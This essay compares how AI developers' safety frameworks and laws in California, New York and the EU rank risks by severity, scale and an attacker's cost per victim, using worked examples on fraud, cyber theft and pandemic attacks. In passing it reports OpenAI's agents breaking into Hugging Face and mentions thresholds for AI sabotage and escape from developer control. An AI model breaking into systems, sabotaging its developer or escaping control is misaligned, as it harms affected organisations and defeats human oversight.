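Most large AI developers choose which risks to prepare for mainly by how much damage they could do, and give much less weight to how much each victim would cost an attacker. They explain these choices in published safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities a company will test for and the safeguards it will add when a model reaches a capability threshold. METR proposed such frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one.

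According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, developers' frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The developers also borrow from one another, so their shared emphasis on severity is weaker evidence that the emphasis is right than a dozen independent judgements would be.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If the economic threshold is $200 billion, reaching it would take about 32 thefts as large as the $6.3 billion one from Binance in October 2026, or 20 worms as destructive as NotPetya.

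OpenAI tracks a risk most closely if it meets five criteria. Fraud is not among the risks it tracks, and the right-hand column shows which criteria AI-assisted fraud would probably meet.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | AI-assisted fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable path from the AI's ability to severe harm | Only if many losses are added together |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Partly, since tests record clicks and trust but not losses |
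| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Not so far |
| Net new | Impossible with 2021 tools at that scale, by that attacker or for that cost | Probably, because of the lower cost |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel immediately, or that no feasible measure can remedy | Probably not |

Gallup's estimate of $68 billion in scam losses for 2025 covers all scams against American adults, most of which would probably have happened without AI. Losses at that rate would pass $200 billion in three years, but banks and governments would have that time to respond. The last criterion therefore counts against any harm that builds up gradually, even if most victims never get their money back.

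OpenAI set a high threshold so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Its other safety work is supposed to deal with smaller harms.

### Where scale and cost enter

Under the "net new" criterion, an old crime can count as new if AI lets someone commit it on a larger scale or for less money. The hypothetical fraud that cost $1,400 per victim before AI and $410 afterwards would qualify.

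The fixed 2021 baseline also matters because a developer who compared each model only with the previous one could miss most of a gradual fall in cost. If each new model halved the cost of an attempt, none would look alarming next to its predecessor, but after five models an attempt would cost about 3% of what it did at the start. However low the cost, OpenAI lists a risk only if it also meets the other four criteria, including severity.

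Scale matters most in the rules for cybersecurity. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It could do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI worries that such a model would greatly increase the volume of existing kinds of attack. This is close to Carlini's argument, since the attacks don't have to be new or clever to be dangerous.

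The higher threshold, "Critical", mostly reflects OpenAI's concern that one person could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. OpenAI has treated some of its models as High since February 2026, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the first model to be designated Critical.

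Under these thresholds, OpenAI must add safeguards to its own models, but other models may be the ones that make attacks cheap. The attackers behind the rise that Britain's NCSC reported in November used cheap open models or resold access to commercial ones. OpenAI can try to detect resold access to its models, but it can't control open models that others have released.

A model reaches the High threshold for biology if it gives meaningful help that lets people with only basic technical training create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI expects such help to make attacks more likely and more frequent. The threshold measures a fall in the fixed cost of an attack, which lets more people attempt one. Measuring this makes sense for a contagious disease because its marginal cost per victim is already zero.

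OpenAI has since begun to revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the decision in August, after the break-in by OpenAI's agents. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the revision will combine monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and release. The company announced no change to its definition of severe harm, so the revision may leave the ranking of risks largely unchanged.

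### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Until April 2025, OpenAI's framework also covered persuasion. The company removed it because persuasion didn't meet the definition of severe harm and because many of the problems seemed to need society-wide solutions. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI instead relies on rules for how its models should behave, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations.

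*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) includes reactions from outside the company. Courtney Radsch, who studies AI ethics at Brookings and other institutions, objected that persuasion could be extremely dangerous to some people, such as children or those living under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their systems were getting closer to posing it.

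Radsch's objection is about harm per victim, which OpenAI's definition considers only when there are thousands of victims. Etzioni's objection has held up well in one respect, since chatbots have now beaten both campaign advertisements and expert debaters in experiments. But an operator still has to pay for people's attention, so the cost per persuaded voter has not fallen nearly as fast as the cost of producing text.

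An AI safety researcher, speaking anonymously to Goldman and Kahn, defended the decision by arguing that persuasion is hard to evaluate before a model's release and is a vaguer category than weapons or cyberattacks. The argument about evaluation now looks weaker, because Hackenburg and colleagues have measured the persuasiveness of 19 models with the same method. Developers still can't measure in advance how many people will talk to a model about politics, who will control it, or whether anyone will come to harm.

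The vagueness comes partly from OpenAI's definition, which measures harm only in deaths or dollars, and partly from persuasion itself. An operation that changed the result of an election could meet the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion better than fraud does, because people would feel the effects quickly and might be unable to reverse them. But the harm would be hard to express in deaths or dollars.

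In May 2026, OpenAI again covered persuasion, now as part of "harmful manipulation", in a separate document called the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The category includes influence operations and election interference. The document explains how the company complies with California's law and with the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Some members of the European Parliament had complained that a draft of the code would make testing for such risks voluntary. The final version includes harmful manipulation among the risks that developers must assess.

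OpenAI still covers manipulation in little detail. The company describes levels of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and gives no levels for it. It also still thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. When it published the new document, OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach. OpenAI therefore seems to have included manipulation because of European rules, not because it changed its mind.

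### How Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta differ

The other large developers also start from severity, but they disagree about how bad a harm must be and which harms qualify.

| Framework | Harm it is meant to prevent | What has thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement |
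| Anthropic (2026) | Existential threats, or fundamental destabilisation of global systems | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Harm "at severe scale", with no number | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misalignment |
| Meta (2025) | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harm | Cyberattacks, scaled fraud, chemical and biological weapons |

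Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the highest thresholds. One covers new chemical or biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Another covers AI systems whose sabotage could make a later global catastrophe much more likely. The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, but Anthropic covers them in another framework written for California's law.

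A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic therefore considers the price of AI labour when that labour could speed up AI development, but it sets no similar threshold for the price of a scam or a cyberattack.

Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in version 3.0, published in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The framework also refers to "additional expected harm" at severe scale, which gives likelihood more weight than a ranking by worst outcome would. But it doesn't define "severe" with a number, so outsiders can't easily tell what would qualify.

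Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, comes closest to the scale-based view. It lists widespread economic damage from scaled, long-form fraud and scams among the catastrophic outcomes it is meant to prevent. Romance-baiting is one example of such fraud.

OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly inspired its criteria. Meta likewise required an outcome to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Yet Meta included large-scale fraud and OpenAI did not. The criteria evidently leave much to judgement, especially whether many separate losses count as one outcome. Anyone who wants developers to take cheap, widespread harm more seriously could therefore make that case under the existing criteria.

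### What the laws count

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk with much lower numbers than OpenAI's. A frontier model, meaning one of the most powerful, must pose a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident. It must also involve one of a few kinds of behaviour:

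- expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape from the control of the developer or user.

The law requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess these risks, and to report critical safety incidents. It doesn't forbid them to release a model that might contribute to such an incident. Its definition of these risks matters mainly because it determines which dangers developers have to assess and tell the public about.

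New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damages. The harm did not have to come from a single incident. Amendments have since brought the law much closer to California's, and it takes effect in January 2027.

The EU AI Act, by contrast, defines systemic risk without specifying a number of deaths or a sum of money. Under the Act, a systemic risk is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and can spread at scale. It must also have a significant impact on the European market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

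| Law | Size of harm | Single incident required | Reach in the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | Yes | No |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | No | No |
| EU AI Act | No fixed amount | No | Yes |

"Reach" in the European definition means the reach of the model, not of one criminal's operation. When officials decide whether a model poses systemic risk, they can consider how many people use it, and they presume a high impact on the market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This suits a danger such as hidden political bias in a popular chatbot better than it suits fraud, because a few hundred scammers using a little-known model could harm a much larger number of people.

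Because the European rules set no fixed amounts, regulators can consider harms that are hard to price, such as a manipulated election. This also makes it harder for developers to predict what their duty covers. A developer in California can compare a scenario with the $1 billion threshold, while one in Europe has to judge what counts as a significant impact on society.

### Two million thefts of $600

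Suppose AI agents defraud 2 million people of $600 each. The total loss of $1.2 billion exceeds the $1 billion threshold in California's law, but the scams meet the law's definition only if they count as a single incident, a term the law doesn't define.

If each theft counts as an incident, the largest loss is $600. If each day's thefts count as one incident and the thefts are spread evenly over a year, each incident involves about 5,500 victims and $3.3 million. If 100 gangs share the victims equally and each gang's thefts count as one incident, each incident comes to $12 million. The loss passes $1 billion only if the whole campaign counts as one incident. Brenner left the same counting question open for one offender with 5,000 victims.

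A court would probably look for a common cause. NotPetya, for example, did $10 billion of damage to many companies in many countries, but all of it came from one piece of malicious software. If one operator gave one instruction and a coordinated group of agents carried it out, there would be a good case for treating the harm as a single incident. The case would be much weaker if 100 unconnected gangs had used the same model.

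SB 53 covers theft by deception, even in a single campaign, only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The scam workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT to draft and translate messages but sent the messages themselves. Their thefts therefore wouldn't qualify, however large the total, though thefts by a fully automated operation might.

The single-incident rule makes sense because a law that added up losses across incidents would probably treat every widely used model as a catastrophic risk, which would do little to help regulators identify the more dangerous models. Gallup estimates that scammers take $68 billion a year from American adults, or $1 billion every five or six days. If AI caused only 2% of that, its share would be $1.36 billion a year.

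Lawmakers could choose a rule between counting each theft separately and adding together everything criminals do with a model. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered damage from "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure. Similar wording for fraud could cover the combined losses from thefts that shared an operator or a set of agents. Prosecutors would still need to show the connection, which would be hard when each victim reports a small loss to a different police force.

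### The European ban on "nudification" apps

European lawmakers have also banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to turn ordinary photographs of real people into fake nude images without their consent. This harm is cheap to inflict and has many victims, and lawmakers acted without asking whether it could ever be a catastrophe. The ban, which also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*.

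The economics resemble those of other scalable attacks. Once somebody builds the app, each further image needs only a photograph and a little computing. The victims may suffer badly, but the harm comes from many separate acts, often by people who know the victim. It would fall far below the thresholds for severe harm that OpenAI and California use.

The ban restricts the supply of the tool. A teenager who wants a fake image of a classmate would have to find an illegal app or learn to run an open model. That raises the cost of the first victim, which may be enough to stop casual users. The ban does much less against someone who already has a working model at home, because that person's cost per additional victim hasn't changed.

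Lawmakers can't easily copy this approach for fraud. An app that digitally undresses people without their consent has almost no legitimate use, so banning it would barely affect honest users. But a model that can write a convincing message from a fake bank can also write one for a real bank, and lawmakers couldn't ban that ability without banning most of what people use language models for.

### The case for narrow catastrophe rules

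Developers can reply that their frameworks are narrow on purpose. Anthropic wants its policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and it handles other concerns through its rules for users and its research on AI's effects on society. Safeguards against the worst outcomes are expensive, and a company that applied them to every harm that is cheap to inflict would have less time and money for each harm.

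Other laws cover many of these harms. Fraud is a crime whether or not AI writes the messages. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people tricked into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000, and the receiving bank pays half of the refund.

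The British rule may do more against AI-assisted fraud than a threshold for language models could. Once messages are cheap, most of a scammer's costs come from reaching people and collecting their money. Banks control part of the collection, while model developers have no comparable power over payments. A bank that has to pay half of each refund has a strong reason to close the accounts scammers use.

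This defence works only if the narrow rules leave other laws in place. Anthropic has proposed that any federal law on catastrophic AI risk should override state law only on matters such as testing the most powerful models, leaving other state laws and people's right to sue intact. If a federal law overrode more than that, victims of small harms could lose protections without getting new ones.

Fraud law still leaves a gap, because it mostly applies after the harm and depends on somebody reporting it. Victims seldom report small losses, and police have little reason to investigate them, as Wall pointed out. A criminal case against a scammer also doesn't show whether a new model made the scam cheaper.

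Developers could fill part of this gap without classifying fraud as a catastrophic risk. Before releasing a model, they could test how much of a long scam it can carry out unaided and at what cost, then share the results with banks and consumer agencies. Gressel and colleagues have shown that a week-long conversation can be tested safely with volunteers. Repeating such a test for each major model would cost far less than the safeguards OpenAI requires at its High threshold, and would give banks some warning before the losses appeared in their figures.

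## Weighing many small harms against rare catastrophes

Rankings by severity and by marginal cost both ignore how likely a harm is, so the first can put an almost impossible disaster at the top and the second can put a trivial nuisance there. Ranking by expected harm includes likelihood, but the order often depends on the probabilities of the worst outcomes, which nobody knows well.

### Three invented threats

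As an illustration, suppose people using AI pose three threats in a given year. A scam wave is almost certain to take $2,000 each from a million people. There is a 10% chance that thieves steal $6 billion from one company. There is a small chance that a group releases a pathogen that kills 10 million people, a loss of $100 trillion if we value each life at $10 million.

| | Scam wave | Large theft | Pandemic attack |
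|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost per additional victim | $400 | $10 million | $0 |
| Harm if it happens | $2 billion | $6 billion | $100 trillion |
| Chance in a year | Almost 100% | 10% | 1 in 10,000, or 1 in a million |
| Expected harm in a year | $2 billion | $600 million | $10 billion, or $100 million |

Ranking the threats by marginal cost per additional victim, lowest first, gives the order pandemic, scams, theft. Ranking them by worst case gives pandemic, theft, scams, even if the whole scam wave counts as one event. Neither ranking accounts for probability, so both would still put the pandemic first if its chance were one in a trillion.

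If the yearly chance of the pandemic is 1 in 50,000, its expected harm equals that of the scam wave. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the pandemic's expected harm is five times that of the scam wave. If the chance is 1 in a million, it is a twentieth, and the pandemic ranks below the theft too.

The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed gave a final median chance of 0.2% for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. If one in 100 such outbreaks were a deliberate attack that killed 10 million, the chance of that attack would be 1 in 50,000, exactly the point where the two threats are equal. But the forecasters' first estimates varied widely. With the same one-in-100 share, the lowest quarter would imply at most $50 million of harm a year from the attack, and the highest quarter at least $10 billion. The forecasters could therefore agree about the attacker's marginal cost and still disagree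 about which threat is worse.

The ranking also depends on the dollar value assigned to a life. At $1 million instead of $10 million, the expected harm from the pandemic would equal that from the scam wave only if the chance of the pandemic were 1 in 5,000.

To rank AI threats, we also need to know how much of each harm AI adds. Suppose the pandemic and the scam wave each have an expected harm of $2 billion. If AI is responsible for a tenth of the scams, it adds $200 million. If it has raised the chance of the pandemic from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 50,000, it adds about $333 million. AI would then add more to the pandemic threat than to the scam threat, although both have the same expected harm.

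### How uncertain the frequent harms are

Frequent harms are easier to count than rare ones, but estimates of their total still differ widely. *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031* (Braue, 2025) reports Cybersecurity Ventures' prediction that cybercrime would cost $10.5 trillion in 2025. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a review for the research organisation GovAI, examined 27 estimates and arrived at about $500 billion a year, with 90% confidence that the true figure is between $100 billion and $1 trillion. That total covers losses from hacking and online fraud, the cost of dealing with incidents, and spending on defence.

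Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers fill gaps in the data. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion in losses for 2024, and most of the complaints came from Americans and American companies. The world total would be about $630 billion if victims report 10% of losses and about $70 billion if they report 90%, assuming losses elsewhere are proportional to the size of the economy. Lukosiute and colleagues think people with large losses may be more likely to report them, which would make the higher figure an overestimate.

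Some of the largest estimates count damage that attackers could do as damage they actually do. Three models that RAND published in 2018 gave totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The first two left out the probability of an attack, and the second treated every asset as exposed, including cornfields. The third, whose total would be about 22% of the world economy, assumed that typical companies would lose as large a share of revenue as those in a database of unusually costly incidents.

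The $500 billion estimate also depends on guesswork. About $200 billion of it comes from a British survey that asked businesses only about the cost of their most disruptive incident. Lukosiute and colleagues multiplied that cost by three to allow for other incidents, although businesses that had been attacked reported about 20 attacks a year on average. The business total would be about $60 billion without the multiplier, and about $1.2 trillion if every attack cost as much as the worst one.

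Another $200 billion or so comes from an American survey of individuals that covered six types of crime. These made up about 30% of cybercrime against individuals, according to the survey's comparison with FBI data. Lukosiute and colleagues use 30% in their calculation, though they also give a figure of 14% for 2024. Using 14% would raise the total for individuals to about $444 billion.

Even so, the estimate helps in judging how much a small change would matter. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year and AI raises that by 20%, it adds $100 billion, close to the damage that some developers treat as catastrophic. A 2% rise would add $10 billion, which equals the expected yearly cost of the invented pandemic if its chance is 1 in 10,000 a year. Someone who lists each kind of scam separately could miss the combined increase, because no single kind would look very large.

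But nobody could detect a 20% rise in totals this uncertain. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest having a standing panel of experts track other signs, such as AI-written code in malware and changes in how many people scam operations employ. Repeating the same survey every year would also help, since a survey that always misses half of all losses can still detect a rise. This works less well when the kinds of crime change quickly, as the fall from 30% to 14% suggests they do.

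### Whether catastrophes deserve extra weight

Some people think that the usual calculations of expected harm give catastrophes too little weight, partly because catastrophes can be permanent. Nobody can bring back 10 million people, and human extinction would also prevent every later life. Matthew Rendall of the University of Nottingham discusses an estimate by Richard Posner, who in 2004 "very conservatively" put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion.

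At $10 million a life, though, $600 trillion is the value of only 60 million people, which would make extinction six times as bad as the hypothetical pandemic. Valuing everyone now alive at $10 million each gives $80 quadrillion. An extinction risk of 1 in 40 million a year would then have the same expected loss as the scam wave, and counting future people would make that probability even lower.

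The main weakness of giving rare catastrophes so much weight is that nobody can tell a chance of 1 in 40 million from one of 1 in 40 billion, so the top-ranked threat may just be the largest disaster anyone has imagined. Rendall raises a different problem. If extinction is so bad because of all the lives it would prevent, the best future might be one with a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living, which most people find hard to accept. The ranking could also count permanence twice, first in the estimate of an event's harm and then as a reason to multiply that estimate.

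Ignoring small probabilities isn't a good answer either. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit concedes that it may be irrational to consider a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but says a nuclear engineer should consider the same chance of killing a million. Small chances also add up. If 100 reactors each had 1,000 parts, and each part had a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a disaster, there would be a disaster about every ten days.

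Parfit's argument is convincing where people can estimate the small chance. An engineer can do this by testing a part thousands of times, but nobody can run repeated tests of a pandemic attack. Parfit shows that a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe matters, but we can't use his argument to work out whether a given catastrophe is that likely.

A stronger reason for extra caution is that some losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the total. Suppose a type of attack has a 1% chance each year of doing $1 trillion of damage and otherwise does $1 billion. The average is about $11 billion a year. But there is an 82% chance that 20 years of records would include no $1 trillion year, and an estimate based on those records would put the average at $1 billion, about one-eleventh of the true figure.

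Past attacks on electricity grids may be misleading in this way. According to GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, a catastrophic attack on the US grid would have to black out around 100 million people for about a week, some 10,000 times the disruption of any grid cyberattack so far. Past attacks aren't enough to rule out one this large or to show that one is likely. For some threats, the worst case is also limited. For example, thieves can't steal more from an exchange than it holds.

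Heavy tails can also distort estimates of everyday crime. Fewer than 80 large businesses gave cost data in the British survey, and that category includes businesses with 250 employees as well as those with 100,000. The average may therefore depend on whether the sample happened to include one very large employer with a costly breach.

The last argument is that people can learn from repeated scams but may get no second chance with a pandemic attack. If banks and police spend a year on the wrong measure against the hypothetical scam wave, the mistake costs up to $2 billion, and they can then try another. The possible lack of a second chance is a good reason to prepare for a pandemic attack before the evidence is complete, but it doesn't determine how much to spend. People can also learn from events that fall short of catastrophe, such as laboratory trials and the Hugging Face break-in.

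### Reasons to put frequent harms first

One argument for prioritizing frequent harms is that we have better evidence about them. The 90% range for the cost of cybercrime runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, a factor of ten. For a major human-caused outbreak, the middle half of the first forecasts spanned a factor of 200, not counting disagreement about how many people would die. The two ranges measure different things, but they suggest that we know much more about the size of the cybercrime problem. We can also see whether a measure against fraud is working. This is harder for pandemic attacks, because we would expect a year to pass without one even if we did nothing to prevent them.

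A dollar total also leaves out who lost the money. Economists often assume that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of wealth, so doubling anyone's wealth improves their wellbeing by the same amount. On that assumption, losing $2,000 hurts someone with $10,000 about 22 times as much as it hurts someone with $200,000. If cheaper attacks spread to poorer people, the harm could grow even if the dollar total stayed the same.

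The totals also leave out victims' psychological trauma, the suffering of people trafficked into scam compounds, and the loss of trust in doing business online. Lukosiute and colleagues do not count these harms, which they think may well exceed the ones they measured. Lost trust hurts even people who never meet a scammer, for example when a customer ignores a genuine warning from the bank. If including such harms doubled the total for the invented scam wave to $4 billion, the pandemic would need a yearly chance of 1 in 25,000 to equal it in expected harm.

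Small harms might even contribute to a catastrophe. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risks. In the decisive kind, a sudden event, typically caused by a superintelligent AI, wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In the accumulative kind, society gradually loses resilience. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where no single emission matters much.

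Small harms can add up to a catastrophe because one failure makes the next more likely or more damaging. Kasirzadeh imagines a 2040 in which fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, governments watch everyone, and automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. People could perhaps cope with any one of these problems, but together they leave governments and markets too weak to handle another crisis.

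This is a thought experiment, so it shows how a collapse could happen without showing that one is likely. Kasirzadeh leaves open how to set the critical thresholds, so it is hard to say how close we are to them. Societies often recover from shocks and sometimes improve their defences afterwards. The accumulative hypothesis is more useful for choosing among frequent harms. It suggests prioritising those that damage people's ability to respond to other problems, such as attacks on hospitals or false emergency warnings, even if ordinary fraud costs more.

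The argument that frequent harms might accumulate into a catastrophe also brings back the problem of unknown probabilities. If the scam wave raised the yearly chance of a $100 trillion collapse by one in a million, its expected harm of $2 billion would rise by $100 million, or 5%. If it raised the chance by 1 in 50,000, its expected harm would double. Someone who puts frequent harms first for this reason is therefore relying on a guess about the probability of a rare catastrophe.

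### Whether small harms can outweigh a death

So far the comparison has assumed that we can add up harms to different people. At $10 million a life, a million losses of $2,000 are as bad as 200 deaths. Many people would think the deaths are much worse.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave an influential argument for that view in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He imagines that Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station and will be in severe pain for an hour unless the station interrupts a football match. On Scanlon's theory, an act is wrong if it goes against principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and only individuals can object to a principle. Jones's objection to the pain is much stronger than any viewer's objection to the interruption, and no single person loses all the viewers' combined enjoyment. The station should therefore help Jones, however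 many people are watching.

Parfit explains in *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism* that Scanlon made two exceptions. If the harms are equal, we should protect the larger number of people. Numbers can also count when one harm is not much smaller than the other. So the theory implies that a death outweighs any number of £1 thefts, but not that it always outweighs a million frauds that leave people homeless.

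In *Comparing Harms*, Alastair Norcross (1997) argues that small harms can always add up to something worse than a death. One death is surely better than some very large number of severe mutilations. Those mutilations are better than a still larger number of slightly less serious injuries, and so on through broken ankles and sprains to mild headaches. If each step is right, one death is better than some enormous number of headaches. To avoid that conclusion, we must reject one of the steps or deny that "better than" carries over from one step to the next. Rejecting the first step would mean saying that one death is worse than the mutilation of everyone in the universe.

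Norcross adds that we already accept such trades. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many American lives, yet most people don't think the government has a duty to impose one, and the main benefit of going faster is convenience. Norcross points out that the victims include children, pedestrians and people who breathe the extra pollution, so it isn't enough to reply that drivers accept the risk and share the benefit.

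*Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) quotes another of Parfit's objections. Suppose that in a community of just over a million people, we can give either one person an extra year of life or everyone else an extra minute. Choosing the year seems right, but if we made that choice once for each member, everyone would gain one year and forgo a million minutes, or about two years, leaving them about a year worse off.

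A commenter on the post replied that this doesn't make the first choice wrong, just as the harm from taking 50 doses of a painkiller in 50 minutes doesn't make a single dose harmful. The blogger answered that each dose makes the next more dangerous, while the choices in Parfit's example don't affect one another. In public policy, Parfit's objection seems hard to avoid, because governments and companies make the same kind of trade repeatedly.

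Parfit thought Scanlon had noticed a real problem but misunderstood its cause. He argued that the mistake is ignoring how benefits are distributed, and that adding them up is fine. Suppose Jack and a million others will all die at 30, and doctors can either let Jack live to 70 or let everyone live to 35. Scanlon's strict rule favours Jack, who has the most to gain, but giving everyone five more years is clearly better. If the others were going to live to 70 anyway, helping Jack would be much more reasonable, because he would be far worse off than they are. This supports giving extra weight to deaths and to frauds against the poor, while still adding up harms.

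Scanlon has had doubts too. In a 2002 reply, quoted in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (Zhang, 2024), he called the part of the book on aggregation the "least satisfactory". In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), he accepts that the original formula has serious problems, but still defends the idea that we should be able to justify our actions to each person they affect.

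A compromise called partial aggregation lets many fairly serious harms outweigh a graver one, but never lets trivial harms do so. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, asks how to apply it when the serious harm is only a risk. The invented threats show why this is difficult. If the pandemic has a yearly chance of 1 in 50,000, each of the world's 8 billion people has about a 1 in 40 million chance of dying in it. At $10 million a life, that is an expected loss of 25 cents. Each person's 1 in 8,000 chance of losing $2,000 to the scam wave is also an expected loss of 25 cents.

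Before anyone knows who the victims will be, then, nobody has a stronger complaint about one threat than the other, but afterwards the people who die have a far stronger complaint than the people who lose $2,000. Refusing to add up small harms therefore favours preventing the pandemic only if we compare what happens to people rather than the risks they face beforehand. Treating tiny risks of death as trivial would also have strange results. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, argues that one death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since on average five of them would die.

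Small harms are easiest to add up when they fall on the same people. Parfit imagines a thousand torturers who each press a button that makes a thousand victims' pain worse by an amount nobody can notice. Together they cause severe pain, so each acts wrongly. A campaign that sends one dissident 1,000 abusive messages also concentrates many small harms on one person. But when a thief takes £1 from each of a million people, no victim loses more than £1, so the case for calling the theft a grave harm depends on adding up losses across people.

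### Where the next dollar does most good

How to divide a budget depends on both the ranking of risks and how much harm each measure prevents for its cost. Suppose the pandemic has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, so its expected yearly harm is $10 billion, five times that of the scam wave. The effects in the table are invented.

| Use of $100 million | Effect | Expected harm prevented | Per dollar |
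|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on suspicious payments | Scam losses fall by 20% | $400 million | $4.00 |
| A second $100 million on payment checks | Scam losses fall by another 4 points | $80 million | $0.80 |
| Safeguards on AI models | Chance of the attack falls by 1% | $100 million | $1.00 |
| The same safeguards, if they work better | Chance of the attack falls by 10% | $1 billion | $10.00 |

If the safeguards lower the chance of an attack by only 1%, the first $100 million should go to payment checks, even though the pandemic is the larger risk. The next $100 million should go to safeguards, because the cheapest ways of stopping scams will already be funded. If the safeguards lower the chance by 10%, they should be funded first. How well a measure works can therefore matter as much as the size of the risk, and it may be just as uncertain. Safeguards prevent little if attackers can switch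 to an open model that is nearly as good, and payment checks prevent less if scammers move to cryptocurrency.

The answer also differs between organisations, because each can act against different threats. A bank can delay a payment but can't make a model refuse to help with a pathogen, while the reverse is true of an AI developer. It would be a mistake for both to work on whichever threat ranks first worldwide.

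### When to raise the cost per victim and when to stop the first success

Raising the attacker's cost per victim works best when attackers want profit and have to pay again for each victim. If a scammer spends $1,500 to take $2,000 from each victim, adding $600 to the cost removes the profit and could end the scam. If the scammer spends $400, adding $600 still leaves a profit of $1,000 and may prevent very little. Costs differ between gangs, so a small increase would probably drive out the least efficient ones first.

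The large theft needs a different response because, like the Binance theft, it would still be very profitable if it cost the thieves ten times as much. Halving their chance of success would reduce the expected loss by $300 million a year. Limiting what a successful thief could take before staff noticed to $500 million would reduce it further, from $600 million to $50 million.

The pandemic attack has no cost per additional victim that defenders could raise. Suppose ten groups each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of success in a year, or about 1 in 50,000 in total. Stopping five of them from trying, or halving each group's chance, would prevent about $1 billion of expected harm a year. Making the first attack more expensive can help only by reducing the number of groups that can attempt it. Because no barrier is perfect, preparing vaccines and other ways to slow the disease if an attack succeeds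 also makes sense.

Some threats call for both approaches. Making ransoms harder to collect could remove criminals' reason to release a ransomware worm, but it would not have stopped NotPetya, which only looked like ransomware. Defending against attackers who aren't after a ransom means preventing the first infections or stopping the worm from spreading.
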